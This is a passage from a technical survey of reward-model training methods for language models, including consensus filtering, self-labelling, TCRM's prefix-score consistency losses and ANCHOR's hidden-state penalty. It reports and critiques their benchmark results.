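The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the previous best open model. Adding the flipped pairs raised the final model's average to 88.6. The version without flipped pairs agreed with 81.2% of a private set of human preferences, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues caution that they didn't verify the flipped pairs rigorously, so some of the added labels may be noise or reflect preferences that few people share.

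### Agreement on where a solution goes wrong

In mathematics, agreement filters can combine two sources of evidence that work very differently. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from the Alibaba team that develops the Qwen language models, did this to train a process reward model in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*.

One source of step labels is sampling. A language model writes eight continuations from each step, and the step counts as correct if at least one reaches the known answer. The other source is an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which checks each step of the solution. Consensus filtering keeps a solution only if both sources place the error at the same step.

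Zhang and colleagues tested each kind of label by training models on it. They scored the models on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The score (F1) is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions. They also had each model choose one of eight solutions and measured how often the chosen solution's final answer was right.

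| Source of the labels | Training samples | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (Lightman and colleagues' step labels) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The filter kept the samples on which the two sources of labels agreed, about 40% of the 860,000. A model trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the labels from sampled continuations, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Filtering reduced training time but not labelling, because both sources had to label all 860,000 samples before the filter could compare their labels.

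This result is a little disappointing, because agreement on the location of an error should be stronger evidence than agreement on which of two responses is better. When there are many possible locations, two sources can both be wrong and still disagree. Suppose again that the sources are right 60% and 70% of the time, with independent errors, and that a wrong source picks one of ten wrong answers at random. They then give the same wrong answer only 1.2% of the time, and 97% of the labels they agree on are right. Real errors aren't random, because some correct steps look wrong and some mistakes are hard to spot, so two sources are more likely to make the same mistake. The filter also removed more than half of the student's training samples, which may have cancelled out part of the gain from better labels.

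In a larger experiment, the filter reduced 3 million samples to 1.5 million, and the models trained on the smaller set did better. Zhang and colleagues then released two models trained with consensus filtering, which scored 73.5 (7 billion parameters) and 78.3 (72 billion) on ProcessBench. The 7-billion-parameter model beat the LLM judge that had helped to label its data, which scored 61.2 when prompted to do the task itself. A model can outperform its labellers if their mistakes differ and the filter removes many of them. But the filter can't explain the whole improvement, because in the smaller experiment training on the filtered data only matched training on the judge's labels, which gave a score of 46.5. More data probably also helped, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a model trained on the judge's labels alone at the larger scale.

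The label sources in the table rank in opposite order on the two tests. Human labels are best on ProcessBench and worst for best-of-8, although the best-of-8 differences are small and a majority vote among the eight answers (66.2%) beats all three. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. A model that penalises these steps does well on ProcessBench but may reject a solution that best-of-8 would count as correct.

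A solution that contains a mistake but could still recover may pass the sampling test and fail the judge's, in which case the filter removes it. SP-PRM's filter similarly removes responses that start badly and end well. Removing such solutions is reasonable when training a model to find mistakes. But reward-guided search needs a model that can identify solutions that can recover, so the gains on ProcessBench are weak evidence that consensus filtering would improve search.

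Consensus filtering needs no human labels for the steps, but it does have an outside check, because the sampled continuations must reach a known answer. Dialogue has no known answer, so this check isn't available there.

### Reward models that select their own training data

Some methods drop the outside check and let the reward model label its own data. In the arithmetic above, such a model is both labeller A and labeller B. The two labellers share every error, so the filter keeps every pair and accuracy doesn't improve. Any benefit has to come from another signal, such as the model's confidence or its earlier labels.

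In an early example, *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on 15% of a dataset's human labels, used it to score the remaining pairs, and retrained it on those it scored with apparent confidence. In the first rounds, a pair qualified if the model gave one response a probability above 55% of being good and the other a probability below 45%. Later rounds included pairs of responses with similar quality if the two probabilities were far enough apart.

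On average across four datasets and three language models, accuracy rose by 7.9 points and ended 0.3 points below that of models trained on all the human labels. On HH-RLHF, for example, a model based on Llama 3 8B went from 56.9% to 68.6%, compared with 70.5% when trained on all the labels. Most of the improvement came where the starting model was weak. On a dataset of programming questions, where training on 15% of the labels already gave nearly the same accuracy as training on all of them, the average gain was 2.4 points. The method seems to be better at applying what the model learned from the human labels more widely than at adding to it.

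The first round of self-labelling added 4.5 points on average, but the second added the least of any round, and one model got worse. This conflicts with Huang and colleagues' theoretical analysis, which concludes that accuracy improves or stays stable. They assume that the starting model and its confident labels are right more than half the time, but that isn't enough to prevent errors from growing. Suppose that in 90% of the confident pairs, one response is more accurate, and the model picks it 80% of the time. In the other 10%, the responses differ mainly in length, and the model always picks the longer, worse one. Overall, 72% of the labels are right, so the assumption holds, but training on the length pairs still reinforces the model's preference for longer responses. Filtering by the model's own confidence can't remove these errors, though a person or an independent model could correct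 them.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, tried to make self-training more stable by giving the model a record of its past verdicts. Their reward model doesn't output a score. It writes a critique of two responses and then picks one. During training, it judges each pair eight times. Votes for one response count as −1 and votes for the other as +1, and the training label depends on the sign of a sum:

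$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{sgn}\big(\text{average of the eight votes} + \text{average of its earlier labels for the pair}\big)$$

If the sum is zero, the pair gets no label in that round. Otherwise, reinforcement learning rewards verdicts that match the label and penalises those that don't. It also gives a small bonus to critiques that resemble the model's other critiques of the same pair. "Consistency" here means agreement between repeated judgements and does not involve prefixes.

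The formula makes early labels hard to change. If the model has labelled a pair once before, with +1, and seven of its eight new votes are −1, the averages are +1 and −0.75. Their sum is positive, so the label stays at +1. Even eight votes of −1 would only bring the sum to zero. This protects the model from sudden swings but also makes its initial mistakes hard to correct.

Liang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-8B on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference judgements, and averaged their results on five benchmarks:

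| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with human labels | 72.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with the model's majority votes | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM | 73.5 |
| ConsistRM without the earlier labels | 70.4 |

The full method slightly outperformed training on human labels with all four language models tested, by 1.0 to 1.6 points. The record of earlier labels seems essential, because without it the model ended up slightly worse than before training.

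The method used human labels to select the data. Before training, Liang and colleagues removed every pair on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label. They report that the accuracy of the model's own labels rose from 80% to 91.5% during training. The starting figure is surprisingly high if it refers to the remaining pairs, since the easiest ones were gone. If the figures leave out pairs without a label, part of the rise could come from wrong labels being dropped rather than corrected.

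More accurate labels may not be the main reason for the improvement. When Liang and colleagues removed the pairs with wrong labels and trained again, the average score hardly changed (73.3). Some of the benefit probably comes from steadier verdicts, since reward models of this kind often change their choice when the two responses swap places. On a test that counts a verdict only if it is right in both orders, the 4-billion-parameter model went from 69.7 to 74.2 with ConsistRM, but only to 71.4 with human labels. Steadiness doesn't explain everything, since the 8-billion-parameter model's largest gain over training with human labels, 2.3 points, was on a benchmark of real users' preferences.

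An outside check matters most when the model is consistently wrong. If the model picks the worse response in seven of eight judgements, ConsistRM rewards those seven and penalises the correct one. It would also reward a stable preference for long answers or lists, which would look perfectly consistent. The benchmark averages don't show whether training strengthened such a bias, because a bias can grow in one kind of pair while overall accuracy improves.

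ConsistRM's results seem to contradict those of Liu and colleagues, who found human guidance essential, but the two experiments didn't use equivalent human labels. In Skywork's tests, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the responses helped far less than labels from the full procedure. ConsistRM outperformed ordinary preference labels by about a point, but it wasn't compared with labels that people had carefully verified, which are much harder to match.

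## Making partial scores consistent without a reference model

Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), which Nikulkov published at Meta in April 2026, uses a single reward model, whereas SP-PRM needs a second one to check every label. TCRM trains the model on full responses in the usual way and adds two loss terms that train its score for each prefix to predict its own score for the finished response.

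### Prefix scores as expected final scores

The aim is for every prefix of $i$ tokens to satisfy

$$r(x, y_{1:i}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) \,\big|\, x,\, y_{1:i}\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average final score over all possible continuations of the response, weighted by how common each is in the training data. This is the expected-score rule from the two-token example, so even a perfect TCRM model could lead a greedy search to the second-best response.

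For a response of $T$ tokens, the two added terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{look}} = \sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(r(x,y_{1:i}) - \mathrm{sg}[r(x,y)]\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(r(x,y_{1:i}) - \mathrm{sg}[r(x,y_{1:i+1})]\big)^2$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ stands for stop-gradient, explained below. The lookahead loss compares each prefix score with the final score, and the smoothness loss compares it with the score one token later. Nikulkov applies both to the preferred and the rejected response, multiplies the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.1, and adds them to the Bradley-Terry loss.

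Minimizing the squared differences makes each prefix score the average of the final scores that follow it. Suppose an opening occurs in three training responses with final scores of 2, 2 and −1. The loss for a prefix score of $s$ is then $2(s-2)^2 + (s+1)^2$, which is lowest at $s = 1$, the mean of the three. The smoothness loss reaches the same result in small steps, because if each score is the average of the possible next scores, it is also the average of the possible final scores. This loss also discourages the score from jumping at filler words.

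Reinforcement learning has long used both kinds of target to train value models, which predict how much reward is still to come. In Monte Carlo learning, the model learns to predict the final result, and in temporal-difference learning, it learns to predict its own next prediction.

The reward model's prefix scores are trained to match its own final score rather than a human judgment. If it overrates long answers, it will also learn to predict those inflated scores from prefixes.

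### What stop-gradient does

In the grape example, the better response has an opening score of −0.5 and a final score of 2. Training can reduce the squared difference of 6.25 by raising the −0.5 or lowering the 2, but lowering the 2 would penalise a good answer for its poor opening. Stop-gradient prevents this by treating the final score as a fixed number in the lookahead loss. That loss then pushes the prefix score towards the final score, and only the Bradley-Terry loss pushes on the final score directly.

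The protection is incomplete because the same parameters produce all the scores. An update that raises the prefix score can shift the final score as a side effect. Nikulkov tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using the lookahead loss without the smoothness loss:

| Weight of the lookahead loss | Final accuracy with stop-gradient | Final accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| 0.01 | 92.7% | 92.6% |
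| 0.1 | 88.3% | 90.8% |
| 1 | 72.8% | 83.8% |

The paper's text states that accuracy falls faster without stop-gradient, but in these figures it falls more slowly. The labels on the two sets of results probably haven't been swapped, because prefix and final scores are closer together at every weight in the set labelled as having no stop-gradient, as one would expect if both scores can move. Accuracy may fall more slowly without stop-gradient because the model can reduce the loss by shrinking all its final scores, which doesn't change their order.

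At TCRM's weight of 0.01, stop-gradient makes no measurable difference. The small weight seems to do more to protect final accuracy.

### Accuracy at the midpoint and at the end

Nikulkov trained two reward models from each of seven language models, one with the Bradley-Terry loss alone and one with TCRM. The data was a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork, with a tenth of the pairs held back for testing. Midpoint accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the first half of the preferred response scores higher than the first half of the rejected one.

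| Starting model | Midpoint: Bradley-Terry | Midpoint: TCRM | Final: Bradley-Terry | Final: TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1% | 88.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |

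Final accuracy never changes by more than 0.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance with about 8,000 test pairs. Midpoint accuracy rises by 22 to 34 points for the five larger models but by only about 5 points for Qwen3 1.7B, less than for the smaller 0.6B model. The paper doesn't explain this. All the models used the same loss weights, and the tests of different weights used Llama 3.1 8B, so the chosen ones may not suit the 1.7B model.

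TCRM also maintained full-response accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark built from other data. It raised the average score from 67.3 to 68.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 73.4 to 74.4 for Qwen3 32B. Of the six models with both results, only Qwen3 14B's score fell, from 72.2 to 71.1.

The midpoint gains depend heavily on the dataset. When Nikulkov trained and tested Llama 3.1 8B on HH-RLHF, TCRM raised midpoint accuracy from 53.3% to 66.1%, while final accuracy went from 72.2% to 72.5%. The model trained on Skywork's data reached only 58.0% at the midpoint of HH-RLHF responses.

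Two features of the test may make the Skywork figures better than they would be in a search. The responses come from several language models, so if one of them wrote most of the preferred responses, its style could reveal the label in the first half. The lengths of the halves also show which full response is longer, which helps a model that has learned to associate length with quality. A search usually compares candidates of equal length, which removes this clue. Cutting both responses to the same number of tokens would remove it from the test too.

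### Expected scores in practice

Nikulkov also found that the prefix scores only approximately match expected final scores. The prediction error falls as the prefix gets longer, as it should. But the higher a prefix scored, the more its final score tended to exceed that score, whereas the error of a true expectation would be unrelated to the current score. The prefix scores are therefore too close to the average, and the model isn't using all the information in the text.

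In another check, the model's early estimates were too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones. This isn't a fault in itself, because even a perfect forecaster's early estimates would be too low on average for responses that turned out well.

Excessive caution does little harm when a search compares two unfinished candidates, since their order may stay the same. It could do more harm when only one candidate is finished. Nikulkov did not test TCRM in reward-guided search.

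The paper instead tests the prefix scores in PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that normally trains a value model alongside the language model. Using one frozen TCRM model as both the reward model and the value model reduced peak memory by 27% and time per training step by 19%, and achieved similar rewards. In a related setup with a small trainable add-on, an LLM judge preferred the resulting language model on 33.7% of prompts and the ordinary PPO model on 34.3%. The prefix scores were evidently good enough to replace a separately trained value model.

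TCRM models were less good at finding mistakes. On ProcessBench, a TCRM model based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on mathematical solutions labelled only by their final answers scored 44.9. The 72-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues trained on step labels scored 78.3. Size explains little of this difference, because their 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5. A TCRM model trained on Skywork's general preference data scored only 23.7.

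This is a hard test for a model that predicts expected scores, because an accurate prediction may barely change after a mistake that solutions often recover from.

### TC-λ: predicting later predictions

A similar method appeared a year earlier for text classification. *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (Maystre, Barello and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to update its prediction after each token. If the classifier gives a film review a 70% chance of being positive, its predictions after one more token should also average 70% across the possible next tokens, because any predictable change should already be included in the first prediction.

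Their loss, TC-λ, gives each prefix a target that mixes the true label $\delta_y$ with the classifier's own later predictions $p$:

$$z_i = \lambda^{T-i}\,\delta_y + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-i}\lambda^{k-1}\,p(\,\cdot \mid x_{1:i+k})$$

With $\lambda = 1$, every prefix gets the true label, just as prefix pairs get inherited labels. With $\lambda = 0$, each prefix learns only from the next prediction. At the last token the sum is empty, so predictions for complete texts are trained on the true label whatever the value of $\lambda$.

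Maystre and colleagues prove that learning from later predictions can need far less data than learning directly from the labels. In their example, sequences pass through layers of $W$ possible states, and the method's squared error for the first layer is $W$ times smaller. This is because sequences that start differently can later reach the same state, so the method can pool information from them about what follows.

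The proof doesn't carry over to text, so it doesn't show that this solves the problem of having only one or a few endings for each opening. If a state is the entire prefix, two responses that have diverged can never reach the same state again, so both methods would give the same answer if they made a separate estimate for each prefix. Any advantage on text has to come from the network generalising across similar prefixes. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that their theory no longer strictly applies to language models.

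Their experiments still show an advantage. The table gives accuracy on complete texts for classifiers with 125 million parameters:

| Training | OHSUMED | Newsgroups | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label on the full text only | 80.6% | 87.9% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| True label on every prefix | 81.1% | 89.0% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| TC-λ | 81.8% | 88.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% |

TC-λ beats training on full texts alone on all four datasets, though sometimes only slightly. The middle row, which is more relevant to the argument about inherited labels, shows that applying the full text's label to every prefix did no harm overall, even without a filter. However, the opening of a news story usually indicates its topic more clearly than the opening of an answer indicates its quality.

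Maystre and colleagues also used TC-λ to predict whether solutions to GSM8K problems would be correct. They generated the first ten tokens of $2N$ solutions, kept the $N$ most promising, and completed only those. This method used 23% to 33% fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, which is direct evidence that such scores can help a search.

Nikulkov adapted TC-λ to preference pairs, applying the Bradley-Terry loss to the final token. This version kept final accuracy close to the baseline, but its midpoint accuracy was lower than TCRM's for all six models compared. For Llama 3.1 8B, midpoint accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 84.7% for TCRM.

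### Intra-Trajectory Consistency: linking neighbouring prefixes

In *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) use inherited labels but don't treat them as equally reliable. Their method needs a frozen language model, which supplies the probability of each next token but doesn't judge the response. The idea is that a predictable token changes little, so the prefixes before and after it should have similar scores.

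Training gives each prefix the label of its full response. It weights that label by the probability of the token separating the prefix from its neighbour, multiplied by the probability the model currently assigns to the right label at the neighbour. If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the weight is 0.72. If the token is unexpected, with a probability of 0.05, the weight falls to 0.04. So when a response suddenly changes direction, as the grape answer does when it corrects itself, the prefixes on either side of that point are only weakly linked.

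This partly resembles SP-PRM's filter. If the student scores the grape answer's opening poorly, confidence in the favourable label is low at the neighbouring prefixes, so the label gets little weight. But here the student's own scores determine the weights, so it may never correct its score for an opening that it consistently underrates.

The Bradley-Terry loss on full responses keeps 90% of the total weight, which preserves accuracy on full responses. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 training pairs, the method raised the average on RewardBench, a test of full-response ranking, from 73.0 to 75.8. Removing the neighbour's confidence from the weights reduced this to 73.5. That version used inherited labels on every prefix, weighted only by token probability, and was still no worse than the baseline. Removing the token probabilities instead reduced the average only to 75.2,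 although the theory depends on them.

Zhou and colleagues don't report midpoint accuracy. In their closest test, they replaced each response's final score with an average of the scores at its last tokens. With an average over roughly ten tokens, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.9 on RewardBench and the baseline fell to 76.0. Their model's scores are therefore more stable than the baseline's near the end of a response, but the test doesn't show whether they are useful after the first sentence.

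### Implicit process rewards

Another approach obtains prefix scores from the formula for the reward itself. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) defines the reward of a response by comparing the probabilities that two language models give it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid x, y_{1:i-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x, y_{1:i-1})}$$

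Training updates $\pi_\phi$, while $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference policy, not a reference reward model. The reward is a sum over tokens, so summing the terms up to token $i$ scores the prefix without step labels. Adding automatically generated step labels did not improve performance further.

The training loss constrains only the total reward. A three-sentence answer with a total reward of 3 could get 1 for each sentence, or 5 for the first and −1 for each of the others, and the loss would be the same. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the scores of individual steps can therefore reflect formatting and other accidental signs of success.

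The method relies only on the loss on the total score to maintain final accuracy. In Nikulkov's comparison, the implicit models had good midpoint accuracy (74% to 80%), but their final accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the Bradley-Terry baseline. Training on prefixes can't have caused this, because the method doesn't train on them separately. The reward formula may be the cause, but these models also used different training software and a much lower learning rate.

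On ProcessBench, the best implicit model scored 43.2, slightly below TCRM's 44.9. Nikulkov chose the rule and threshold for detecting errors separately for each model, using the GSM8K part of the benchmark. On the other three parts, TCRM averaged 36.9, while an implicit model that was scored without the reference policy averaged 37.8. TCRM's small lead therefore depends on GSM8K, the part used to choose the settings.

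Gao and colleagues keep the formula but train the model to predict from every prefix whether the final answer will be correct. They divide the sum by the number of tokens so far, so that prefixes don't get extreme scores just for being long. They label each prefix with the final outcome, which they take to show whether that continuation succeeded, not whether every step was right.

| Starting model | Best-of-N: implicit | Best-of-N: prefix training | ProcessBench: implicit | ProcessBench: prefix training |
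|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25.1% | 28.1% | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.7% | 46.8% | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.4% | 8.6% | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3% | 20.7% | 30.0 | 38.3 |

The best-of-N results are averages over two mathematics tests and several values of N. Selection among complete solutions did not get worse, although the loss has no separate term for them. A complete solution is the last prefix and has the same weight as every other, and the nearly complete prefixes before it provide almost the same training signal.

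The choice of weights still matters. With Qwen3 0.6B, giving later prefixes more weight raised best-of-N accuracy on one of the mathematics tests from 45.2% to 46.5%, while giving earlier prefixes more weight lowered it to 43.1%. On ProcessBench, early weighting did better, scoring 40.1 compared with 37.2 for late weighting. So there is some tension between judging complete solutions and judging early steps, even when prefix training helps with both overall.

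### Why full-response accuracy doesn't settle the question

Xie and colleagues use a reference reward model because, they argue, training for consistency alone can damage a reward model's understanding. TCRM is the clearest counterexample, since it makes prefix scores much more predictive while losing almost no full-response accuracy. The gains from prefix training in the other experiments also make it hard to argue that such damage is inevitable.

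The way these methods treat full responses may explain the difference. TCRM and Intra-Trajectory Consistency keep a separate loss for full responses, and TC-λ always gives them their true label. When Xie and colleagues train a student without the reference, the loss covers only pairs of prefixes cut at random points, so pairs of full responses are rare and get no extra weight. Continuing to train that student on pairs of full responses might have prevented much of the damage without a reference model, but no one has published this test.

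This counterexample is limited because midpoint accuracy measures agreement with labels inherited from the full responses, not with human judgement of the two halves. The 88.9% accuracy is therefore evidence only that the model is good at predicting which full response people will prefer. It could do this using clues that no reader would count as quality, such as a particular language model's style. Nikulkov didn't ask people to compare the prefixes, or use language models as a substitute, as Xie and colleagues did.

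High accuracy on finished responses doesn't fill this gap, because a model can rank them as people do and still rank their openings differently. This difference may not matter for a search, but it could matter for a system that warns users about a bad answer before the answer is finished.

The percentages also can't show whether TCRM or SP-PRM is better. TCRM's 88.9% midpoint accuracy comes from Skywork's data, while the roughly 65% label agreement that SP-PRM's students reached at 50 tokens comes from HH-RLHF, where even full-response accuracy is only about 72%. On HH-RLHF, TCRM's midpoint accuracy is 66.1%, close to SP-PRM's figure. This is no evidence that the two methods perform equally well, because they started from different models and half of a response can be much shorter or longer than 50 tokens. The TCRM paper has no equivalent of SP-PRM's main results, the GPT-4 win rates.

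## Penalising departure from a frozen model during training

SP-PRM uses its reference before training, to decide which prefix pairs the student learns from and how much each one counts. A frozen model can also act during training. The student then learns from every pair, but its loss includes a penalty that grows as it moves away from the frozen model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda D$$

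Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, $D$ measures the distance between the two models, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Methods of this kind differ mainly in what $D$ compares.

### Scores, reward gaps and representations

The simplest penalty compares the scores that the student $r_\theta$ and the frozen reward model $r_\phi$ give to each response in a pair:

$$D_{\text{score}} = \big(r_\theta(x,y^w) - r_\phi(x,y^w)\big)^2 + \big(r_\theta(x,y^l) - r_\phi(x,y^l)\big)^2$$

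Another penalty compares only their reward gaps:

$$D_{\text{gap}} = \Big(\big[r_\theta(x,y^w) - r_\theta(x,y^l)\big] - \big[r_\phi(x,y^w) - r_\phi(x,y^l)\big]\Big)^2$$

In the grape example, the two openings scored −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose these are the reference's scores and the student gives 9.5 and 10.5. Both models have a gap of −1, so $D_{\text{gap}}$ is zero, but $D_{\text{score}}$ is 200. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss or the result of a search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate. Keeping the scores themselves close to the reference's is useful when their level matters, as in CARDS, which replaces a segment if its reward is too low.

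A penalty can also apply to the model's internal representations. A language model computes a vector for each token, called a hidden state, and a reward model's output layer turns the last of these vectors into a score. With $h_t$ for the hidden state at token $t$, $d$ for the number of entries in it and $T$ for the number of tokens, the penalty for one response is

$$D_{\text{rep}} = \frac{1}{dT}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert h_{\theta,t} - h_{\text{ref},t} \big\rVert^2$$

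Penalising differences between the student's hidden states and the frozen model's doesn't tie the student to any particular ranking. The penalty limits changes in the features that the student extracts from a text, but not in how its output layer weights them. Two reward models with identical hidden states can therefore rank every pair in opposite ways if their output weights have opposite signs. The two models' hidden states also have to be comparable, so the frozen model is normally an earlier copy of the student.

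### Matching a reference's reward gaps

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) used gap matching to fix a problem with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the model's implicit reward, the same log-ratio with a reference policy that implicit process reward models use.

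Most pairs have only one label, so the loss on a pair can always fall further if the gap grows. Fisch and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the loss can reach its minimum even if the language model gives the preferred responses almost no probability, as long as the rejected ones get none. The solution they propose is to train a reward model on the pairs and then make the language model's implicit gaps match that model's gaps:

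$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r_\phi(x,y^1) - r_\phi(x,y^2) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^1|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^2|x)}{\pi_\theta(y^2|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^1|x)}\right)^2\right]$$

This is $D_{\text{gap}}$ without the label loss, so human choices affect the language model only through the reward model. The target gaps are finite, so training can stop once the language model's gaps match them. A gap penalty would similarly limit the growth in gaps that SP-PRM's filter encourages.

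If $r_\phi$ were the true reward and the data covered every response, minimising this loss would give the same language model as ideal RLHF. In practice $r_\phi$ is only an estimate, and Fisch and colleagues warn that matching a single poor one can still produce degenerate behaviour. They therefore also try a family of reward models. In each batch, the language model matches whichever member is closest to its implicit gaps, while a KL penalty keeps it near the reference policy. A small family may contain no good reward model, while a very varied one leaves the language model almost no room to improve, because some member will score nearly any change as worse.

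To test this, Fisch and colleagues built summarisation datasets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the comparisons. They trained the family's five reward models on subsets with different amounts of length bias. They report that distillation, especially with the KL penalty, did significantly better than DPO when the data were biased and about as well when they weren't. The student was a language model that writes text, so the results are only indirect evidence about training a reward model.

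*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies gap matching to a student reward model. A large language model, the teacher, scores both responses on a numerical scale, and the student is trained to reproduce the difference. A second term trains the student to predict the teacher's own written answers, so that it doesn't lose its general knowledge of language. The teacher also rewrites rejected responses with as few changes as possible. For example, it corrects `L[0]` to `L[-1]` in an answer about getting the last element of a Python list. The two versions have nearly the same style and length, so the student has to learn from the correction.

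The student had 3 billion parameters, and the teacher was either GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench when the teacher supplied all the preference judgements:

| Training of the student | GPT-4o as teacher | Qwen3-14B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on the teacher's choices | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| SteerLM (fits scores instead of gaps) | 74.5 | 74.0 |
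| RM-Distiller | 79.5 | 80.2 |

The improvement over SteerLM can't be credited to gap matching alone, because RM-Distiller also trains on the rewritten pairs and has the extra language term. The student's score approached those of its teachers, GPT-4o (82.4) and Qwen3-14B (83.9), which judged the test pairs directly.

### Holding hidden states near a pretrained copy

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) introduces ANCHOR, a method that penalises changes in hidden states. It is designed for weak-to-strong training, in which a large student learns from a smaller model's labels. This setup imitates a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It also resembles training on inherited labels, because many of the labels are wrong in both cases.

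Le and colleagues split each preference dataset in two. They trained a weak teacher with 1 to 2 billion parameters on the correct labels in one half, then used it to label the other half with probabilities. They trained a student with 8 billion parameters on those probabilities, adding the penalty $\lambda D_{\text{rep}}$ to its loss for both responses in each pair. The frozen model was a copy of the student from before this training, and the penalty covered the last layer's hidden states at every token of the response. They then tested the student on the dataset its training data came from and on others with different prompts, writing styles and labelling rules.

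The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly by Llama models trained on HelpSteer3. Anthropic Helpful is the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Student, no penalty | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Student, $\lambda = 10^{-2}$ | 76.6 | 58.2 | 70.2 |
| Student, $\lambda = 10^{-3}$ | 76.7 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
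| Student, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Same model trained on correct labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

Every penalty helped here, and the weakest, $10^{-4}$, helped most. Le and colleagues tested no smaller penalty, so the best value may be lower still. Their measurements of the hidden states fit this pattern. The best student had moved further from the frozen copy than the student with the strongest penalty, but generally less far than students trained without a penalty. With an extremely strong penalty, only the output layer could still learn.

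These are some of the method's best results. On average, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.9 points over 24 combinations of model, training dataset and unfamiliar test dataset, and by 1.1 points on the original datasets. Most of the accuracy lost on unfamiliar data comes from the change of dataset rather than from weak labels. Models trained on correct labels from one dataset were 5.2 points less accurate on a second dataset than models trained on that second dataset. Weak labels added 1.15 points to this gap without the penalty and 0.23 with it.

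The penalty can also make transfer worse. A Qwen3-8B student trained on HelpSteer3 had an accuracy on Anthropic Helpful of 59.4% without the penalty, 56.8% with $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ and 54.3% with $\lambda = 10^{-2}$.

Other ways to restrict training recovered part of the benefit. With the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, stopping early raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 56.8%. Penalising changes in the model's weights raised it to 57.1%, and did better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback (72.9%). Staying near the starting point therefore seems sound, but it is less certain that penalising changes in hidden states works better than penalising changes in weights.

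ANCHOR also raised the share of correct choices by 2.2 points on average when Llama reward models chose among four responses to UltraFeedback prompts. The penalty added about 14% to training time in one representative run, because the frozen copy has to process every response too.

The frozen model here is a general language network with no trained output layer for rewards. It can't rank two responses, and it has no stated confidence that could be calibrated or miscalibrated. So it can't detect a wrong label, as SP-PRM's reference is supposed to do, but it also has no mistaken rankings to pass on. Its influence is more general. It makes it costly for the student to abandon features it already had in favour of ones that only fit the new labels. (The frozen copies weren't completely untrained in matters of preference. The Llama one, for example, had already been tuned to follow instructions.)

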